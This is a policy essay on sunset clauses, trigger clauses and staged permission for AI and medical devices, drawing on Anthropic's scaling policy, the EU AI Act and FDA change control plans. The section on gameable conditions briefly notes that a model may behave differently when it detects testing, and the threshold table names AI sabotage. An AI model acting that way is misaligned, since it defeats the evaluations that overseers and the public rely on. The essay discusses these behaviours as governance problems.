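When a temporary rule expires, an older law often takes effect again, but the calculation assumes that no rule remains. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on the merits of the temporary one. A legislator who thinks a temporary rule is poor may still vote to renew it if the older law is worse.

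### Duties, powers and exemptions

What a sunset clause does to public protection depends on what expires:

| What expires | If the legislature does nothing | Who has to ask for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A duty, such as testing a chatbot | Companies no longer have to do it | The people it protects |
| A power, such as changing a list of high-risk uses | Officials can no longer use it | The officials |
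| An exemption, such as one from state AI laws | The ordinary rules apply again | The companies it benefits |

Sunset clauses suit exemptions best. A company that wants to keep an exemption knows what it is worth, has the money to argue for it, and holds most of the evidence about whether the exemption has done harm. The people a safety duty protects often don't know that it protects them, and are unlikely to organise to renew it before it expires. Sunset clauses suit temporary waivers for AI trials for the same reasons.

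Letting a rule expire can sometimes make the public less safe. For example, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. If that exemption expired, companies might stop warning each other about attacks. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026, would extend the exemption to 2035.

### The Commission's powers under Article 97

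The European Commission's power to change the EU AI Act's high-risk list has a time limit but, unusually, is renewed by default. Under *Article 97*, the Commission has this power and several others for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on their use at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The powers then continue for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, by about the start of May 2029. Two newer powers run for five years from 27 July 2026 on the same terms.

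The powers continue if nobody acts, so this is not a sunset clause in the strict sense. But either the Parliament or the Council can end them alone, without a new law, whereas amending the Act requires both. The Act also lets either of them revoke the powers at any time, so the five-year limit mainly adds a report and an occasion to discuss it.

After an objection in 2029, companies would still owe the same duties for every use on the list, but the Commission could no longer add dangerous uses or remove harmless ones. Its yearly reviews of the lists would also stop. The list would change only if the EU passed new legislation.

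### Time-limited bars on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a ban on enforcing state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws viewed as "facilitating" AI. A compromise would have cut the period to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block state enforcement, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

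The ten-year bar would have been a moratorium for the states and an exemption with a sunset clause for AI companies, but the expiry date would have been too distant to have much effect at first. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a law with a ten-year term as permanent in its early years. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, given that OpenAI did not exist a decade before the Senate's vote.

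The Great American AI Act would impose a shorter and narrower bar on state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the act's sponsors, the bar would cover only state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and would end three years after the act became law. States could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the bar would most affect laws like the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

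The draft would replace the duties in those laws with federal ones, and the summary gives no end date for them. If the bar expired, developers would still have federal duties and the states could add their own. A deadlock in Congress would leave people with at least as much protection as before, a sensible default if the duties matter. Congress would also have new evidence when it decided whether to renew the bar. Unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't limit reporting to incidents that caused actual harm, so some cases like the 2026 break-ins during testing might come to light.

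Funding is a weaker point in the draft, which authorises $100 million a year for the federal centre that would license auditors and receive incident reports, but only for 2027 to 2029. The centre could also charge fees. If those fell short and Congress provided no more money, the duties would remain in force but there would be fewer people to check compliance, which would have much the same effect as letting part of the law expire.

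The draft would also require states and local boards that receive certain federal training money to consider AI job forecasts when they update their lists of occupations in demand. This duty, which is similar to the yearly form in the calculation above, would expire after five years. No one would have to repeal it if the forecasts proved useless, and the boards could keep using them voluntarily if they were good.

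None of this is law yet. A separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Objections to sunset clauses

Every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. Suppose an exemption is worth $100 million a year to a company, which values each year at 95 per cent of the year before. A permanent exemption is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $2 billion. A three-year exemption is worth 100 + 95 + 90, or about $285 million, so the company has less reason to spend heavily on getting it. But it will have to lobby again in three years to keep the exemption, and Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one. They may therefore favour sunset clauses for their own benefit.

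*Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim, including better information. *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* (Fagan and Faure, 2012) replies that Kysar's case is compelling for tax but applied too broadly. The subject does seem to matter, because legislators learn little about a tax break by waiting three years but could learn a great deal about AI. Gersen's hope that repeated lobbying will reward honesty also depends on evidence, because legislators can punish a false forecast only if somebody has checked it. For AI, that evidence would have to come from incident reports, audits and independent research.

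A company may also invest too little in complying with a rule that it expects to end. Suppose a developer can build a monitoring system for $30 million that lasts ten years, or hire consultants for $6 million a year. If it expects the duty to lapse after three years, the consultants look cheaper, at $18 million. But if the duty is renewed until the tenth year, they will have cost $60 million. However, *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A developer that has learned to search its test records for break-ins may keep doing so because it wants to know about them, but it is less likely to keep performing a duty that only costs it money.

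The most serious objection is that people may lose protection because legislators did nothing. Colorado's wind-up year partly answers this by giving the legislature a second chance after it misses the deadline. Automatic extension, as in Article 97, answers it more fully. But the Archbridge summary advises against automatic extensions because it found that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is real. If that is right, making a sunset clause safer also makes it less effective, whatever the deadline.

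A legislature can reduce the conflict by putting the end date on the details of a rule and making the basic duty permanent. For example, a law might permanently require developers to assess the risk of catastrophe and report what they find, but require a particular test only until 2030. If that deadline passed without a vote, developers could stop using the test but would still have to assess and report the risk.

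## Trigger clauses, which change a rule when a condition is met

Review clauses and sunset clauses both follow the calendar. A trigger clause responds to events, changing what a rule requires once a stated condition is met. It needs four parts, which the rule for medical chatbots could supply like this:

- a condition that somebody can measure (the chatbot missed more than 5 per cent of emergencies in a quarter's sample of real conversations);
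- somebody who decides whether the condition is met (the regulator's statisticians);
- a consequence (a nurse must check every conversation about chest pain);
- a way back (the checks end after two consecutive quarters at 5 per cent or below).

With only a review clause, a panel might not read the same figures for 18 months. A trigger also lets legislators decide the response before any particular company has money at stake. But they have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which measurement will matter and what response will suit it. They can also easily forget to include a condition for restoring the original rule. Without one, a single bad quarter would leave nurses checking conversations long after the developer had fixed the fault.

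Triggers differ mainly in the kind of condition they use:

| Condition | Example | What changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (California's SB 53) | The developer must publish reports about the model | The developer, by counting |
| Capability | A model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon (Anthropic's safety framework) | The model needs stronger protections | Anthropic |
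| Incident | Somebody steals a model's weights and a person dies as a result (SB 53) | The developer must tell the state within 15 days | The developer |
| Readiness | Technical standards are available (the EU's 2025 proposal) | Duties for high-risk systems start | The European Commission |

An incident can trigger more than a reporting requirement. For example, a city could suspend a robotaxi fleet after any crash that kills a pedestrian, and lift the suspension when an investigator confirms that the company has fixed the cause.

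### How a computing threshold drifts

SB 53's threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations while improved training methods reduce the computing needed to produce a given ability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, says efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles three times in four years, so an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would then take 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the law would no longer cover a model trained with that amount.

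Progress may now be faster than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes an example in which efficiency triples every year. That is a halving time of about 7.6 months, and it makes a large difference:

| Time since the law set the threshold | Operations needed if they halve every 16 months | Operations needed if they halve every 7.6 months |
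|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 years | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Anthropic offers the tripling as an illustration, not a measurement, and it could even be too slow. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Some of that speedup may come from extra computing power, so it doesn't convert directly into a halving time.

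A legislature could account for the drift by having the law lower the threshold automatically each year, but this works only if the assumed rate is about right. If the law assumed a halving time of 16 months and the true figure was 7.6 months, the threshold would be ten times too high after four years. California's yearly review could do better, since even at the faster rate a threshold would be only three times too high after a year. But the legislature would have to act on each recommendation.

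Legislators also need to decide what the threshold is for. A fixed number eventually fails, whether it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability or to single out the most advanced developers. For the first purpose, the threshold should fall as the ability takes less computing to achieve, and for the second, it should rise as those developers use more computing.

Laws use computing power anyway because it is easy to count. A developer can estimate it before training and so know its duties in advance, and an outsider with the right records can check the figure without arguing about what the model can do. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then someone could have stolen it. Spending is another possible measure. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single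 model. But a spending threshold also goes out of date, because computing gets cheaper.

Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which developers must test their models and publish the results, but it would be a poor way to decide which models to ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold for testing, the result is an unnecessary report.

### If-then commitments

Triggers based on capability came into AI policy mostly through developers' own promises. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep ordinary users from easily getting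 that help.

A trigger clause appeals to people who disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive. Those who expect one next year get a commitment now, while those who expect none for decades face little burden unless one arrives sooner.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which several laws now require. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, commits the developer to testing for them, and describes the protections each ability calls for. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company.

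### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped protections into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that posed dangers such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic left the levels above it largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached a threshold without adequate protections. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe.

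One of these triggers has clearly taken effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models, adding stronger security and software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better screening methods than it otherwise would have. That is the company's own account, but the protections exist. Anthropic didn't need proof that a model was dangerous to activate them, and it applied them as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

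Anthropic has revised the policy eight times:

| Version | Main changes to thresholds and promises | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without help now prompts more testing, not stronger protections. Fixed tests give way to a reasoned case that the model is far from a threshold. Full assessments may be six months apart instead of three. | That ability was less dangerous than it had assumed, fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left no time to improve the tests. |
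| 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for AI that does AI research becomes two. Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next level in advance. | Abilities do not come in neat levels. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. | The main danger was many people getting round the safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the commitment to pause and turns its most demanding promises into recommendations for the whole industry. | One company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. |
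| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated research twice and the one for new biological weapons once. The trust can now request outside review. | The research threshold was hard to define, and the biology threshold did not match the danger closely enough. |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

Version 2.2 came out in the same month as the ASL-3 activation, so Anthropic narrowed a protection just before it had to provide it. The stated reason is plausible, but a commitment is weaker than it appears if the company that made it can change it just before it takes effect.

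The larger change came with version 3.0, for which Anthropic gave three main reasons. It could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not responded to the growing evidence of danger as it had hoped. And the protections for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, since RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

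Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises. They changed their minds partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Version 2.0 had widened the emergency exception to cover any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent protections. They thought it more honest to drop the promise to pause than to keep it and use the exception. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, though the company still largely assesses its own work.

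Under the current policy, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry:

| Threshold | What Anthropic promises | What it thinks every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | To keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | To extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Even well-funded teams won't become much more likely to cause one |
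| AI systems that could sabotage sensitive work | To describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in its reports | The systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research | To do ambitious security research, log and analyse critical development work, and test its models' alignment and safeguards | Neither hostile states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

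Anthropic would still delay a model that crosses the last threshold in two situations: if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match the model, or if it has strong evidence that every rival at that level has contained the risk, and it needs time to contain the risk equally well. Anthropic admits it often won't have the information about other companies that both conditions require.

### The biology threshold in November 2026

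Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains the two biology thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher.

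In November it judged that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

That doubt is reasonable. Anthropic's models already pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so those tests can't separate a model just below the threshold from one well above it. The most direct test would involve making a new weapon, so nobody can run it. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes take months, and the best-known one studied 153 beginners, so it didn't test whether a model can replace leading experts. Increasingly uncertain verdicts give some warning if ability rises gradually, but not if it jumps between one model and the next.

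Anthropic's release arrangements limit the damage from a wrong verdict. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. But these arrangements won't help if somebody gets round the safeguards or steals the weights.

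### The EU's readiness trigger

The European Commission proposed a different kind of trigger in November 2025, because the technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties were late. The duties would apply to systems on the high-risk list six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support tools were sufficiently available. They would apply by 2 December 2027 even without that confirmation. High-risk systems inside regulated products would have up to 12 months after confirmation, with a final date of 2 August 2028.

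The Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and set fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A Parliament spokesperson told the legal news service Out-Law that the legislators hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable. The dates are the same as the proposal's final ones.

The legislators' reason makes sense for a company that has to redesign its products. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, the duties would have started on 1 September, and a company that had planned for December would have had six months to change its plans. People could also disagree about when standards and tools were "sufficiently" available, so companies and campaigners would have lobbied the Commission.

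Fixed dates ruled out an earlier start, but one was probably unlikely anyway. The Commission would have had to confirm readiness before 2 June 2027 for the duties to start before December 2027. In October 2026 all but one of the standards were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. The trigger also offered no extra protection against late standards, since the duties would have started in December 2027 with or without them.

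### When nobody notices the crossing

A developer can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research without knowing it. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate observed over at least three generations of models built without much of that help. It must also be plausible that AI's own research caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. In the policy's example, computing and efficiency each triple in a year, which multiplies effective computing by 9. Twice that rate would multiply it by 81 in a year.

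In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings and concluded that the threshold had been crossed by early November.

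On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had said that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

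METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 helps explain the confusion, because a measurement that uncertain can't show whether progress has passed 2. The evidence also comes late, since the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can test the model. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. Its policy addresses this delay by counting what the company "expects" as well as what it observes. That allows earlier action, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

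Another remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and the relevant ability doubles every four months. The ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the trigger should sit at about a third of the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024 because it didn't think the science could support a precise number. A rough buffer still seems better than none if the alternative is learning that a model is dangerous only after it has passed that level.

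A developer can also recognize that it has crossed a threshold but miss that the required protection isn't working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The trigger had worked, but nobody had checked the resulting protection well enough. A clause that requires protections should therefore also require regular tests of them.

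### When the decider gains by saying no

A company that must stop work if it finds a dangerous ability has a strong reason not to find one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one argument for rewriting its policy, saying that reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

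Anthropic's handling of the research threshold supports either a suspicious or a charitable reading. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the August report called it "plausible" that acceleration exceeded 2, while the public was told only that it had not yet reached that level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. But Anthropic had given METR that evidence, and it declared the threshold met within a week of METR's review.

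By then the declaration also required less of Anthropic, which had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Meeting the threshold now mainly committed it to security, monitoring and testing work that it already planned. It is unclear whether the declaration also triggers outside review. The policy requires that review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic based its declaration on future models and had just said that its newest released model fell short, so the requirement may not apply to any model it has released.

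The company did more than its policy required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These steps show that a developer may slow down without a binding trigger, but not that it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it.

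Amodei also announced a trigger for a restriction that ends automatically. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference fits his argument that the whole industry should slow down, since a company that waited three months alone could fall behind rivals that didn't wait.

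When the decision-maker has a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy is to have someone else decide. Anthropic says in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. Those third parties would need to see the evidence that METR saw and be able to publish enough of it for others to check their verdict.

### False alarms

The trigger goes off if the chatbot misses more than 5 per cent of emergencies in a quarter. Suppose its true miss rate is 4 per cent, which is acceptable, and each quarter's sample contains 200 emergencies. By chance alone, the chatbot will miss 11 or more in about 18 per cent of quarters. Over a year, there is a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and each one requires nurses to check conversations for at least two quarters.

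The regulator could require two bad quarters in a row. The chance of a false alarm in any pair of quarters is then only about 3 per cent. If the chatbot's true rate rose to 8 per cent, the stricter trigger would still have an 87 per cent chance of detecting it in the first two quarters, but patients would be at risk for three months longer. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error, so it may work better than a more complicated rule.

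The safeguards themselves also produce false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce these mistakes, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company kept the blocks on riskier work in virology and toxicology.

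This is a practical example of relaxing a restriction. Anthropic started with broad protection and narrowed it after learning where it did more harm than good. But it made that decision alone, and an 85 per cent cut in blocks is welcome only if the safeguards still catch dangerous requests.

### Conditions that people can game

A developer could legally avoid SB 53 by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the law's threshold. The model would be almost as capable as one just above it. The legislature could lower the threshold, but another developer could then stop just below the new one. Basing duties on several measures would make this harder, but it would also make the law more complicated.

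Capability tests can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer could also put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities and truthfully report a low score. Readiness triggers can be delayed. Under the Commission's proposal, a company with specialists on the committees that write standards could have postponed its own duties by working slowly, though only until the final date.

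The simplest way to game a condition is to rewrite it. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks the research threshold may have been crossed. The new wording made clear that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady rate suggests the trend will continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. No evidence shows that it changed the wording to avoid the threshold, and it declared the threshold met four months later. Its board also has to approve changes, and the company publishes them. Still, if a law let a regulated company redefine its own threshold, everyone would have to trust the company's motives. A legislature can avoid this problem by letting the company propose a new definition but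 requiring someone else to approve it.

### Automatic triggers and official judgement

An automatic trigger depends only on a count or a date, so companies can work out in advance when it will apply, and nobody can lobby an official to ignore it. But it still applies after the measurement has stopped being meaningful, as when a computing threshold no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. If an official decides instead, they can take account of new methods, odd results and unforeseen evidence, but they may also hesitate, give in to pressure or wait for proof that arrives too late.

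How much judgement a trigger needs depends on what it sets off. As with tightening a rule, the regulator should act once the chance of danger exceeds *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*), where *S* is now the harm done by a needless response and *L* the harm done by a missed danger. If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a needless outside test, the regulator should order the test once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. For a pause that would do a third as much harm as the danger it might prevent, the threshold is 25 per cent. A rough automatic measure is good enough to trigger the test, but somebody should examine the evidence before a pause.

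A law could therefore use the two in sequence. Passing a computing threshold would automatically require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities. A high score would automatically bring in an outside assessor, who would have 30 days to decide whether the model needed stronger protections. If the assessor had not decided by then, the protections would apply until it did. The developer would have a reason to hand over its evidence quickly, because a delay could bring the protections into force.

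## Permission granted in stages and for systems that change

A trigger clause changes what a rule requires of everyone it covers, but a regulator can also change what one system may do without changing the rule. Under staged permission, the regulator first approves a narrow use, then widens, narrows or ends the permission as evidence about that system comes in. With one-time approval, the regulator has to make the whole decision before launch, when it knows least about the system.

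For example, the regulator of medical chatbots could first let one chatbot advise 5,000 adults at ten clinics, with a nurse reading every conversation. If the chatbot catches enough emergencies to meet the 95 per cent pass mark, it may advise adults across the country, and later children. If its results get worse, it goes back a stage. The pass mark is the same at every stage, so a weaker chatbot might never get past the first.

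Staged permission gets harder when the system itself changes. A permit describes the version the regulator examined, but the maker may replace that version within months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed answer to this problem for medical devices.

### How a change control plan works

The maker of a medical device must normally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software often would have to submit many applications. Instead, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application, an option that FDA suggested in 2019 and Congress authorised in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

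FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. It gives their expected frequency, and explains whether software will make them automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
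3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker should not release it and should record the failure. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new application, and selling the changed device without one would generally be illegal.

### A retrained X-ray reader

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a device that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original device catches 85 per cent of misplaced tubes. Its plan allows a retrained version if that version catches significantly more and raises false alarms on at most 10 per cent of correctly placed tubes. The plan also covers some additional makes of X-ray machine.

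| What the maker does | Test result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the device on new X-rays | It catches 364 of 400 misplaced tubes (91%), with 160 false alarms in 2,000 (8%) | The maker releases it, updates the label and tells hospitals |
| Retrains it again | It catches 94%, with 12% false alarms | The maker records a failure and keeps the earlier version |
| Connects it to an X-ray machine that the plan covers | It works as well as on the old machines | The maker releases it |
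| Retrains it, but changes how experts decide which tubes are misplaced | It catches 92%, with 8% false alarms | The maker needs a new application, because it didn't follow the protocol |
| Teaches it to spot collapsed lungs too | It is as accurate as it is on tubes | The maker needs a new application, because this is a new job |

Small losses can add up over several updates. If the plan let the share of tubes the device catches fall by up to 2 percentage points with each update, that share could drop by 10 points after five updates without the device ever failing a test. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

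Lucky passes are harder to prevent. Suppose a retraining that achieves nothing has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A maker that tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass if the attempts are independent. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither FDA's plans nor the EU's AI Act explicitly calls for reporting how often retraining fails its tests. Since FDA wants makers to record failures, it could ask for that number too.

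A planned update can be modest, as it was for Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Its maker used a change control plan to develop a second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version recognised 37 of the 83 people with the disease, and the old one 34. The new version also correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for the old one.

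Those differences could be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets of recognising more than 30 per cent of cases and correctly clearing more than 80 per cent of other patients. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. That margin is generous for a device that had found only 41 per cent of cases, although the update passed comfortably. Both versions found only about 12 per cent of cases in patients whose lungs still worked well.

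### Low uptake and unsolved problems

Few makers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent) had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues call this low use a "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. The public documents for 28 per cent of the plans left out at least one of four recommended elements, such as how the maker will tell users about changes.

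*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 16.7 per cent (28 of 168 devices). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in one year would leave only 15 for the other two years. The studies may have defined a plan differently, but both found that most devices had none. Most may lack one because makers have to describe future versions in some detail, and many may not know what they will want to change.

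The plans also work better for changes that a maker chooses than for changes in the world around the device. In Chakraborty's simulation, a model that would have passed at approval crossed its safety limit by the sixth month, although nobody had modified it. FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, but Chakraborty objects that its guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety over time. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, explains that FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance because such a decline is not a reportable event.

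An update that improves a device can still confuse its users. A radiologist may have learned over two years which kinds of X-ray the tube reader gets wrong, and one update could make that knowledge useless. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe users who can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. They would set a threshold so that makers tell each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how much that group should rely on the system. If makers announced every change, users would stop reading the notices.

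Devices built on large language models are even harder to regulate this way. In February 2026 Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on change control plans for three real products, one of which summarises patients' notes. The workshop report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, says participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the model's instructions, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. That is a serious limitation, because suppliers replace these models often. Some makers also use one AI model to judge another's output, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on the plans sets no thresholds for validating the judging model.

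The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not if the provider described the change in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider that wrote only "periodic retraining to improve performance" might claim the exemption for almost anything.

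### Accelerated drug approval

FDA has a much longer record of staged permission with drugs. Since 1992 it has approved some treatments for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, FDA can withdraw the approval.

The trials often ran late. In September 2022, the US health department's Inspector General reported that the FDA had granted 278 of these approvals and that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

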